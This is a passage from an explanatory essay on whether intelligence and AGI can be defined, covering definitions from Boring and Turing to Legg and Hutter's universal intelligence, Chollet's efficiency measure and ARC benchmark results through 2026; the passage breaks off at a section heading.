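# Can intelligence be defined, and does arguing about whether AI has it distract from making AI beneficial and controllable?

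## What is in dispute, and why have experts not agreed on a definition?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that people do by thinking, and the name is also used for the machines themselves. The best known today are language models, programs trained first to predict large amounts of text and then in reasoning, conduct and particular tasks. People argued about whether a machine could be intelligent long before language models existed, and they have never agreed on what "intelligent" means. A newer dispute concerns the argument itself, which some researchers think takes effort away from making AI beneficial (good for people by the standard of their own aims) and keeping it under human control.

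The computer scientist John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a funding proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. He and three co-authors conjectured that a machine could simulate any feature of intelligence if someone described that feature precisely enough, but they did not say what intelligence is. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes this to the proposal's purpose of raising money, and mentions "automata studies" and "complex information processing" as other names the field might have had. The linguist Emily Bender is more critical. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the phrase was a marketing term from its first use, and that people now apply it to protein-structure prediction, chess programs, machine translation and software that purports to identify criminals from photographs.

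Bender was also one of five researchers whom Sara Talpos interviewed for the magazine *Undark* in September 2026 about whether AI can ever match human intelligence. The others were the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Anima Anandkumar, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the cognitive scientist Benjamin Bergen. According to Stephen Downes's commentary on the interviews, *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?* (2026), most of the five thought human and machine intelligence differ in kind. But they were not all talking about the same thing. Bender pointed to how people attach meaning to words, which happens inside the speaker. Gopnik denies that intelligence is a single general ability, and if she is right, there is no single thing for a machine to match. Somebody could accept both points and still expect AI to do most office work better than people do. Downes thinks human and machine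 intelligence are fundamentally the same, and complains that the interviewees described differences without explaining what produces them. How people attach meaning to words is unexplained, and a definition of intelligence would not explain it.

### Three questions under one heading

The *Undark* question combines at least three others: what "intelligence" means, whether a particular system fits that meaning, and whether anything practical depends on the answer.

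People can easily mistake a disagreement about the word "intelligence" for a disagreement about what machines can do. *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, a 2026 article in The Decoder, reported the views of several leading researchers. Yann LeCun held that current language models are not intelligent, because intelligence is shown by solving a new problem without prior training, not by stored knowledge or learned skill. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said that if someone had shown him today's models seven years earlier, he would probably have called them artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested label for AI about as broadly able as a person. LeCun could accept everything Vinyals said about the models' strength in mathematics and code and still not call them intelligent.

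Whether a system counts as intelligent has practical consequences in some cases and not in others. A program that finds security holes in a bank's software finds them whatever anyone calls it. The bank needs to know the program's capabilities, meaning what people can show it to do under stated conditions, however it does it. It also needs to know about alignment, the match between what a system pursues and what people intend, and control, people's ability to set what the system is for and to correct or stop it. Alignment and control matter more when the system is an agent, which doesn't only answer but takes many steps towards a goal, running programs or sending messages as it goes. The bank can assess all of this without deciding whether the program is intelligent, but a contract that changes who owns what when AGI arrives requires someone to decide whether it has arrived. Aguilera Briones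 (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, makes a similar distinction, arguing that somebody must define the category before anyone can rule on claims of arrival, regulatory triggers or contractual rights that mention AGI, while research on how systems behave and what risks they carry can continue without the label.

Consciousness is a further question, because clever behaviour does not settle whether a creature or machine feels anything. Edward Wasserman, who has studied pigeons for more than forty years, told Nautilus in *The Evolutionary Arc From Pigeon Brains to Machine Consciousness* that he is highly sceptical of equating intelligent behaviour with inner experience. *What do we mean by the word ‘Intelligence’?* suggests that some people may nevertheless include experience in their definition of intelligence. By that definition, a system with no inner life could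 be extremely capable without being intelligent.

### Kinds of definition

People write definitions for different purposes, and a complaint that is fair against one kind may miss another entirely.

A dictionary definition describes how people use a word. The American Heritage Dictionary defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge", which is correct if English speakers use the word that way. Such a definition is weak when people have only just encountered something and talk about it in conflicting ways.

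A stipulation states how an author will use a word. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or finding effective means to an end. A stipulation cannot be false, but it can be useless, or it can mislead readers who return to the ordinary meaning partway through the argument. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (Notes from the Circus) criticizes this change of meaning in podcast discussions of AI, where "better at a task" becomes "generally smarter" and then "able to pursue a future of its own choosing" without anyone defending the steps.

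Some definitions do little more than name intelligence, leaving the explanation for later. The psychologists R. M. and A. W. Yerkes wrote that intelligence refers to a group of functions, "no one of which is completely or accurately known in man". Similarly, people could point to water for thousands of years before chemists found out what it was.

Operational definitions fix a word's meaning by specifying how to measure or test for what it names. The famous one for intelligence comes from the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 magazine article *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, which defines intelligence as what the tests test. Sternberg and Kaufman, in *Human abilities*, call this empty and circular, which it is when taken on its own. In context, Boring was making a more modest proposal based on observations. When a large group of people takes an intelligence test, their scores vary widely,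 and the scores barely change when they take it again. On a different test, the differences among them stay roughly the same. The tests were therefore measuring something stable, and Boring proposed to call it intelligence "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". He regretted that psychologists had not picked a more technical word.

The charge of circularity is partly right, because Boring took "ready-made" tests and never explained what makes something an intelligence test. But the correlations are a finding about people, and they could have come out otherwise. They also limit where the definition applies. Boring refused to count an animal's success in a maze as a sign of intelligence until correlations tied maze-running to the factor that the human tests have in common. By the same standard, a language model's high score on an examination written for people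 does not yet show that the examination measures in the model what it measures in a student. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Walter Lippmann (1922) had made a broader version of the complaint a few months earlier in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*. He argued that a foot rule works on both soldiers and bricks because people have learned to isolate length wherever it occurs, whereas the intelligence test is "quite a different sort of measure".

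In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he thought was too meaningless to discuss. He objected that answering it from the common usage of "machine" and "think" would require something like a Gallup poll. He asked instead whether a machine could do well in a game where a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He did not offer the game as a definition of thinking. He allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and such a machine could lose the game.

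Turing's replacement question only helps if people accept it in place of the old one, and on the whole they have not. Mitchell told the journal *Nature*, in *A test of artificial intelligence*, that "really dumb chatbots" met Turing's criterion decades ago. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, treats machines that can pass as a recent development, seventy-five years after the paper. They can disagree about the date because Turing predicted how machines would do in five-minute conversations but never set a pass mark. More importantly, Mitchell counts the early chatbots' success against the test, so she was already judging it by a notion of intelligence she held.

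### How far the experts differ

Psychologists have surveyed experts on the definition of intelligence at least twice. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published the views of fourteen leading investigators. According to a reference article from the publisher EBSCO, most of them equated intelligence with one or more specific abilities. Lewis Terman chose abstract thinking, others chose the ability to learn or to adapt, and a few included non-intellectual qualities such as perseverance. Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the survey sixty-five years later with twenty-four experts, and Sternberg (1986), in *What Is Intelligence?*, introduced the result as two dozen definitions. Learning and adapting still featured in the definitions, along with a new element, metacognition, which is the understanding and control of one's own thinking. The editors saw progress in this,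 though in their preface they still called intelligence "an elusive construct for an elusive field".

The longest list is by two AI researchers. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy: eighteen from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and professional bodies, thirty-five from psychologists and eighteen from people in AI. They thought the variety was partly on the surface, with many authors making the same point in different words. From the recurring features they drew a one-line summary, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they also turned into a formula. ("Agent" here covers anything that acts in surroundings, people and animals included.)

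The summary is fair to the list as a whole but is closer to the AI researchers' definitions than to the psychologists'. Ten of the eighteen definitions from AI researchers mention goals or ends, compared with only about five of the thirty-five from psychologists. The summary leaves out the reference to culture in Anne Anastasi's definition, which describes abilities "required for survival and advancement within a particular culture". It also omits L. L. Thurstone's capacity to inhibit an instinctive response. Some definitions differ in substance as well as wording. Marvin Minsky defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems, while Roger Schank defined it as getting better over time. A language model whose training has ended may solve hard problems without getting better at them, apart from what it picks up within one conversation. Such a model would be intelligent by Minsky's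 definition but not by Schank's.

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) conducted a survey similar to the poll Turing had dismissed. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, they asked researchers in language technology, machine learning, neuroscience and neighbouring fields about ten possible criteria of intelligence, and received 303 complete answers. The respondents agreed on the criteria more than the history would suggest. About 86% chose generalisation (coping with new kinds of data and situations), about 83% chose adaptability, and about 83% chose reasoning. But 62% thought that no existing test measures intelligence adequately, and only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent.

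About 56% of students called the systems intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers said they were not, even though the two groups had picked nearly the same criteria. Different definitions of intelligence are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, unless they differ in ways that a list of ten criteria would miss. The groups may have disagreed about what the systems could do. Each criterion came with only a one-line explanation, so they may also have understood "reasoning" differently, a possibility that Højer and colleagues raise. Respondents answered between November 2024 and January 2025, so the 29% is a poor guide to what the same people would say about the models of late 2026. They were volunteers, mostly academics in Europe and North America.

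Definitions of AGI vary more widely, because "general" is also disputed. Generality is the breadth of tasks that a system can do or can learn to do, and authors disagree about which tasks matter and whether doing or learning should count. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists an early definition by Mark Gubrud, from 1997, which covers systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and are usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. The charter of the AI company OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet OpenAI's definition but fail Gubrud's because it was of little use in military operations. The definition of superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at almost all mental tasks, has the same uncertainties, and it is also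 difficult to measure performance that no person can match.

Aguilera Briones sorts definitions of AGI into six groups by what each author counts as an achievement. Five of the groups look for performance on tasks, the replacement of paid labour, a place on a scale of depth and breadth, a profile across the mental abilities that psychologists test, or efficiency in learning new skills. The sixth declines to count anything. He then uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test a typical claim against all six, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only the definitions based on task performance support the claim. Those based on the scale, the psychological profile and the learning of skills do not, the economic ones need data on replaced labour that the claim does not supply, and the sixth group will not answer yes or no. Aguilera Briones did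 the sorting and scoring alone, so the results are one informed reader's judgment, but they fit the public argument. Four scholars at the University of California, San Diego argued in *Nature* in 2026 that generally intelligent machines already exist by reasonable standards, as Daily Nous reported in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the four had reached their conclusion by redefining the term.

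### An essentially contested concept?

Perhaps agreement was never to be had. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that competent people go on disputing the proper use of certain concepts without end, and that they do so reasonably, each side having real arguments. Democracy and art were among his examples. He called such concepts essentially contested and gave seven conditions for them:

1. The concept is appraisive: to apply it is to credit somebody with a valued achievement.
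2. The achievement is complex, though people value it as a whole.
3. People can describe it in rival ways by giving its parts different weights.
4. It is open, so that new circumstances can change what counts, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use, and uses the concept against them.
6. All sides trace their use back to an original exemplar whose authority they accept.
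7. The continuing competition plausibly helps to sustain or develop what was good in the exemplar.

Intelligence easily meets the early conditions, because calling someone intelligent is a compliment and intelligence has parts that people weigh differently. Haier, Flynn and Sternberg each answered the title question of *Can we define Intelligence?* (2016), and James Flynn made the weighing part of his definition. He would identify the mental problems that people in a given time and place most want solved, then see who learns to solve them better or faster, given equal opportunity. His evidence was a puzzle test called Raven's Progressive Matrices, on which the Dutch average rose from 80 in 1952 to 100 in 1982. Flynn concluded that the country had come to care more about the abstract logic that schools teach and the test rewards, since he did not believe that the Dutch of 1952 were close to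 mental disability.

Aguilera Briones applies Gallie's conditions to AGI and finds several of them met, but leaves open whether the rival parties share an exemplar. From this partial fit he predicts only that further evidence of capability will not end the dispute by itself. The human mind is the obvious candidate for an exemplar, since almost everyone in the Copenhagen survey called humans intelligent. The seventh condition seems harder to meet, because it is not clear what the dispute over AGI helps to sustain. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) goes further, tracing the lack of consensus to conflicting values and adding that political, social and ethical values *should* shape what people count as intelligence. If values drove the whole disagreement, the survey respondents' criteria should have varied more than they did. But the survey did not ask respondents to rank their criteria, and people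 who chose the same three could rank them in opposite orders.

### Temperature and life

Many scientists would answer that these disagreements need not delay research. Richard Haier, in his exchange with Flynn and Sternberg, says that psychologists have agreed on a definition well enough to make progress for more than a hundred years, and that the definition changes with new findings, just as the meanings of "atom" and "gene" did.

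Temperature is the most encouraging precedent. Instrument makers were producing good thermometers in the early eighteenth century, long before physicists could explain what a thermometer measures. A mercury and an alcohol thermometer set to match at two fixed points gave slightly different readings in between, and nobody had a true temperature to check them against. The philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) that experimenters dealt with this by favouring the instruments that agreed best with one another. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale that did not depend on any particular substance, and physicists later connected temperature with the motion of molecules. Boring's definition of intelligence corresponds to the early thermometer stage, and he plainly expected the later stages to follow.

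The physicists succeeded despite their bad thermometers because the thermometers nearly agreed. Human intelligence tests also nearly agree, as Boring noticed. The leading measures of AGI do not. Aguilera Briones concludes that three of the most cited "are three quantities" rather than three estimates of the same one.

Biologists discovered cells, heredity and evolution without an agreed definition of life, and they still disagree about whether viruses are alive. A working definition that NASA uses, a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution, does not clearly cover a mule, which is alive but cannot breed. The philosopher Carol Cleland and the astronomer Christopher Chyba argued in 2002 that defining life today is like defining water before anyone knew about molecules. At best, people could have listed water's familiar properties, and that list would have misclassified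 some substances. Cleland and Chyba advised looking for a theory of life first.

Biologists can study frogs without waiting for a definition of life, but the lack of one matters in unfamiliar cases. In 1976 the two Viking landers tested Martian soil for life, using criteria that scientists had settled beforehand. One experiment gave the result that its designers had said would indicate life, but another instrument found no organic matter native to the soil, and most scientists concluded that some unfamiliar chemistry had produced the positive result. The designers had based their tests on life on Earth, and once the results came in they had to argue about what the tests had measured. Researchers face much the same problem when they give a language model an exam made for people.

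## Can intelligence be defined mathematically?

A definition that didn't refer to people or their exams would avoid this problem. Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to write one in *Universal Intelligence*. They summarised intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turned that summary into an equation. They wanted it to apply to a person, a fly, a robot or a chatbot without favouring any of them.

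### Universal intelligence, step by step

The equation describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. An agent is any rule that sets the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment is the same kind of rule for observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice this from the results and change its guess.

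Legg and Hutter use rewards to give the agent its goal because they could not assume that every agent understands language. They borrowed this method from animal trainers, who give a dog a treat when it does what they want. The agent's success in an environment, V, is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total never exceeds 1, so that they don't have to decide how much a reward now is worth compared with a reward later.

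The "wide range of environments" becomes every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter weight each one by its simplicity, which they measure with Kolmogorov complexity, K. This is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on some chosen computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. Nearly all irregular strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves. Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight, and an agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum of its successes:

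Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over all the environments μ, and Υ is the Greek letter upsilon.

Simple environments dominate this sum. One that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, though a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that knows only its past observations is in the same position as the test-taker, and the weights favour agents that bet on simple explanations. Complexity is different from difficulty, though. An enormously complex world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does has a high K but requires no skill.

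*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to link intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection is serious because the equation has no other basis for weighting the environments.

The equation ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions scores higher, because almost every environment has some regularity that the table can record. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores below the table-keeper because it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a small weight. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, scores highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with what has happened so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest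 expected reward. Legg and Hutter do not know where a person would rank. They suggest that people might not do very well compared with some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

Nobody can compute Υ, because it depends on K. Finding K exactly requires ruling out every shorter program, but some shorter programs run without any sign of whether they will ever stop, and no general method can determine which ones will. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test, and compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one without any pattern. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern either, but if statisticians defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, somebody could construct a sequence that followed an obvious rule and still passed them all.

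A practical test could run an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments and weight the results. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, noting that the measure is only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but never reach it. An earlier, related test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, is computable because it replaces K with a measure that also counts a program's running time. Test-takers give the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Legg and Hutter say that the C-Test gave intuitively reasonable results with people, but they object that test-takers only have to work out a pattern, never to act.

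### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so the score does too. Suppose only three environments existed, a maze, a card game and an auction, and two agents, A and B, earned the rewards in this table. The complexities are far smaller than realistic ones to keep the arithmetic short.

| Environment | A's expected reward | B's expected reward | K and weight, first language | K and weight, second language |
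|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2 bits, 0.25 | 5 bits, 0.03125 |
| Card game | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 bits, 0.125 | 3 bits, 0.125 |
| Auction | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 bits, 0.03125 | 2 bits, 0.25 |

In the first language, A scores 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.03125, or about 0.253, and B scores 0.228, so A is more intelligent. In the second language, mazes have longer descriptions and auctions have shorter ones, so B scores 0.338 and A scores 0.078, even though the agents and environments haven't changed.

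The choice of language matters more in Υ than it usually does for Kolmogorov complexity, which mathematicians value for hardly depending on that choice. A program written for one machine will run on another if a translator goes in front of it, so changing machines changes K by at most the length of the translator. A translator of a few hundred bits is negligible for a string with a complexity of a billion bits. It is not negligible in Υ, because K is in the exponent, where even the three-bit shift in the table changes a weight by a factor of eight, and because most of the weight lies on environments with very short programs.

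Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change which agent scores higher. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large this effect can be. Their example uses AIXI, the ideal agent on the original machine, and an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to the maximum forever. On a suitably designed reference machine, the description of this environment is so short that it gets 99.9% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

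Leike and Hutter get the second result by giving most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a particular strategy and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. Legg and Hutter had described a similar trap in 2007. A man lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks of each one, "Yes or No?" Every yes wins the note until the thirteenth round, when a yes gets you shot. They wanted yes to count as the intelligent answer even in that round, because nothing in the first twelve had given any warning. That verdict is reasonable if such traps carry little weight, but on Leike and Hutter's machine they carry most of it.

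Experience corrects a bad starting point in pure prediction. A forecaster sees the next item in a sequence whatever they guessed, so a poor choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent, however, sees only the consequences of what it does. If it starts out treating any departure from routine as ruinous, it will never depart from routine and never find out that it was wrong. Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence measure, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

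The obvious reply is that Leike and Hutter's machines are contrived. Nobody would choose a language with a basic command that ruins any agent departing from a particular strategy, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines unnatural. Legg and Hutter had suggested allowing only simple reference machines. They expected the choice among these to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, which cope with many kinds of environment. The worked example gives this some support, since the winner depends on the language only because A and B have opposite strengths. If A had earned more than B in all three environments, A would have won in every language.

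Leike and Hutter prove, however, that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one, because one can always construct an environment in which the seemingly weaker agent does better. Any ranking therefore has to come from the weights, so the defence needs an independent account of which machines are natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to provide one by studying how easily universal machines simulate one another. He hoped that the probabilities would settle into a stable pattern that identified the natural machines, but no such pattern exists.

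Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine. Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. Judging from their figures, the rule would probably also exclude less than one might hope. A machine that holds an agent to a fixed strategy, for as long as the agent expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, can run the standard machine's programs with about ten extra bits. The translator in the other direction is longer, but not by much if the strategy is simple, such as doing nothing.

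People could also agree on a machine, as they agreed on the metre, so that scores from different laboratories would be comparable. But while measuring in feet instead of metres never changes which of two people is taller, choosing a different machine can change which of two systems scores higher.

### Learning instead of skill

Legg and Hutter judge agents entirely by results. When critics raised the case of a machine that looks up answers in a gigantic table, Legg and Hutter replied that they did not care how a machine worked if it could succeed in a huge range of environments. By contrast, the AI researcher François Chollet thinks it matters how a machine succeeds. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a learning system turns its experience and prior knowledge into skill at new tasks.

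Chollet's definition uses three quantities besides skill. Priors are whatever the system has before it starts on the task, including anything its programmers put in. Experience is the information it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what that experience covered. For a given level of skill at a given task, the core of his formula is generalization difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. He then averages over a stated range of tasks. If two programs end up playing a new card game equally well, but one has played twenty hands and the other twenty million, the first is far more intelligent by his definition. The gigantic table would do badly, as would a program whose author wrote in the winning strategy, since the author did the learning.

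This captures part of what people mean by intelligence. A pupil who picks up algebra in a week seems brighter than one who needs a year, even if both then get full marks. But people also call an experienced surgeon intelligent for what she can do now, however long she took to learn it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, similarly holds that efficient learning is surely a manifestation of intelligence, but that the "sprawling intuitive notion" probably doesn't reduce to it.

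Universal intelligence gives some credit for fast learning, because an agent that learns slowly misses out on reward in the meantime, but Legg and Hutter refuse to take computing resources into account. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, takes the opposite view. Its *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task and treats efficiency as part of true intelligence. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, finds more than a thousandfold difference in efficiency between systems of similar accuracy and takes this to confirm Chollet's insight. But the survey compares cost with performance, which is not quite what Chollet proposed, because his formula counts priors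 and experience against a system. A system may be cheap to run because somebody paid for an enormous amount of training beforehand.

Chollet's quantities also cannot be computed exactly, because he defines them with the same branch of mathematics that Kolmogorov complexity comes from. He thinks people should compare general AI with human intelligence, on the basis of similar priors, and he built his test for that comparison rather than trying to be neutral between humans and machines.

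### What the ARC tests measure

That test was ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is new to the test-taker, which controls for experience. To control for priors, the puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic understanding of objects, numbers and space that people have without schooling. A language model starts with much more than that, including whatever its training data contain about such puzzles, and the score is not adjusted for it.

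ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, followed the original. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, instead uses small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the aim and the rules. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best player sets the standard. A system's score on a level is the ratio of that person's number of actions to its own, squared, with a maximum of 1. If the person needed 10 actions and the system needed 100, the system gets 1%. Only actions that change the game count, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

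This scoring method is closer to Chollet's definition than the percentage of grids solved, because every action is a piece of experience. It also makes the scores harder to interpret. A system could get about 63% by finishing every level with a quarter more actions than the human standard, or by matching that standard on levels that carry 63% of the weight and failing the rest. Most people would score below 100%, since the standard is nearly the best of ten.

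All the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March. By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and that month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in a run that cost 26,000 dollars, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported the results of the annual contest, published on 4 December. The best ARC-AGI-3 entry scored 72.56%. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and the top team scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Outside the contest, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but only with a special adapter from its provider.

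The adapter matters because of an argument in July about what the test measured. ARC Prize's official set-up had discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the same model could keep its reasoning, and summarise older material instead of losing it, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new overall score as 38.3%, compared with the official 7.8%. That is nearly a fivefold rise, so OpenAI's "tripled" probably refers to a higher starting figure from its own runs. Chollet replied that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them, but software built for the benchmark is not. By September the standard set-up let a model carry forward notes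 of its own choosing.

Chollet's definition explains why he draws the line there. Software written for the test contains its programmers' understanding of the test, which counts as priors. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a hand-made set of aids for one game, it scored 97.1%, and on an unfamiliar game it scored 0%. The contest winners have a milder version of the same problem. Simon Frieder, co-author of the Viennese team's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, restates Chollet's idea that the decisive question is how efficiently an AI acquires the ability to solve new tasks, not how many it can solve after training. The team's program did work out the rules of unseen puzzles from a few examples, without internet access. But its builders had studied the contest's format, so they deserve some of the credit for the 91.25% score.

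Training can have the same effect as hand-made software. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar games, though nobody has shown that it used the actual ones. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with familiar mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. ARC Prize attributes the model's lead to stronger reasoning, and practice and reasoning may both have contributed. Aguilera Briones warns that Chollet's approach may define AGI so narrowly that the benchmark measures a talent for one class of puzzle, which after 2026 is a more pressing worry than whether machines can solve the puzzles.

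### Two newer definitions

Researchers have continued to propose definitions. Three useful criteria for judging a definition are whether anyone can compute its result, whether it avoids favouring humans or machines, and whether it excludes trivial systems.

*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) starts from the fact that a program for making pictures has no obvious goal or reward. It defines intelligence as the ability to produce more examples of a concept after being given some. A panel of judges, who may be people or programs, scores the original and new examples from 0 to 1. The system is "ε-intelligent" for that concept if no judge's scores for the two sets differ by more than a small amount, ε. For example, a system would be intelligent at the style of Studio Ghibli films if judges could not tell its frames from real ones. Turing's game is a special case in which the concept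 is human conversation and the judges are people.

This measure is easy to compute with suitable judges, but it fails badly on trivial systems. The formal definition doesn't require the new items to differ from the originals, so a photocopier that returned the examples it was given would score perfectly on every concept that fits on paper, because every judge would give identical sets identical scores. Ng accepts part of this objection. He allows systems that rely on memorisation, and systems that cannot learn, to count as intelligent, and treats learning ability as a separate dimension, to which Chollet's measure belongs. Requiring new items would rule out the photocopier but would not help with the choice of judges, whose own margin of error, as Ng notes, limits how good a performance they can verify.

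In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) reviews six existing definitions and prefers the ability to predict, but adds that an intelligent system must also be able to benefit from its predictions. The addition is sensible, since a program that forecast every storm perfectly would be no better off for it. Prediction is relatively easy to score in the same way for people and machines, by comparing forecasts with what happens.

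Benefit is much harder to score, because someone has to say what is good for the system. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. A program has no offspring and perhaps no interests, so its benefit is whatever its designer or examiner decides to count. Narrow systems are also a problem, because a program that predicted the price of one share and traded on it profitably would both predict and benefit. To rank it below a person, Chen needs a rule for how many kinds of prediction matter, and how much.

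Chen judges definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to existing usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Carnap thought such definitions could be more or less satisfactory, but not true or false. Zoologists, for example, narrowed "fish" to exclude whales because the narrower sense was more useful to them. Carnap developed the criteria while working on "probability", and concluded that people had been using the word for two things, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, with no broader concept covering both. Chen hopes to find a single concept of intelligence, but Carnap's example suggests there may be two, what a system can do now and how efficiently it can learn to do something else. Legg and Hutter's formula is mainly about the first and Chollet's is about the second, which would explain why neither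 has replaced the other.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) treats AGI as relative to a family of tasks, the probability of meeting each task, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources. He proves that, under this definition, a claim of generality that leaves out the probabilities is undefined rather than false. A very small change in those probabilities can be enough to stop a system from counting as AGI. He also proves that no program could correctly decide, for every system, whether it qualifies, though this doesn't rule out establishing it for a particular system.

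Majumdar's probabilities serve the same purpose as Legg and Hutter's weights, and Chollet faces the same decision when he chooses which tasks to average over. Once someone has made these choices, the mathematics determines exactly what follows, and people who disagree about a system can find out whether they disagree about its abilities or about which tasks should count. They cannot use the mathematics to decide whether mazes should count for more than auctions.

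## Is any intelligence general, and do today's systems have it?

The choice between mazes and auctions would matter less if whoever did well at one usually did well at the other. People who are good at one mental task do tend to be good at others. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, so someone with a large vocabulary was also more likely than average to be quick at arithmetic. He proposed that a single underlying ability, which he called g for general intelligence, contributed to all the scores.

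### One ability or many?

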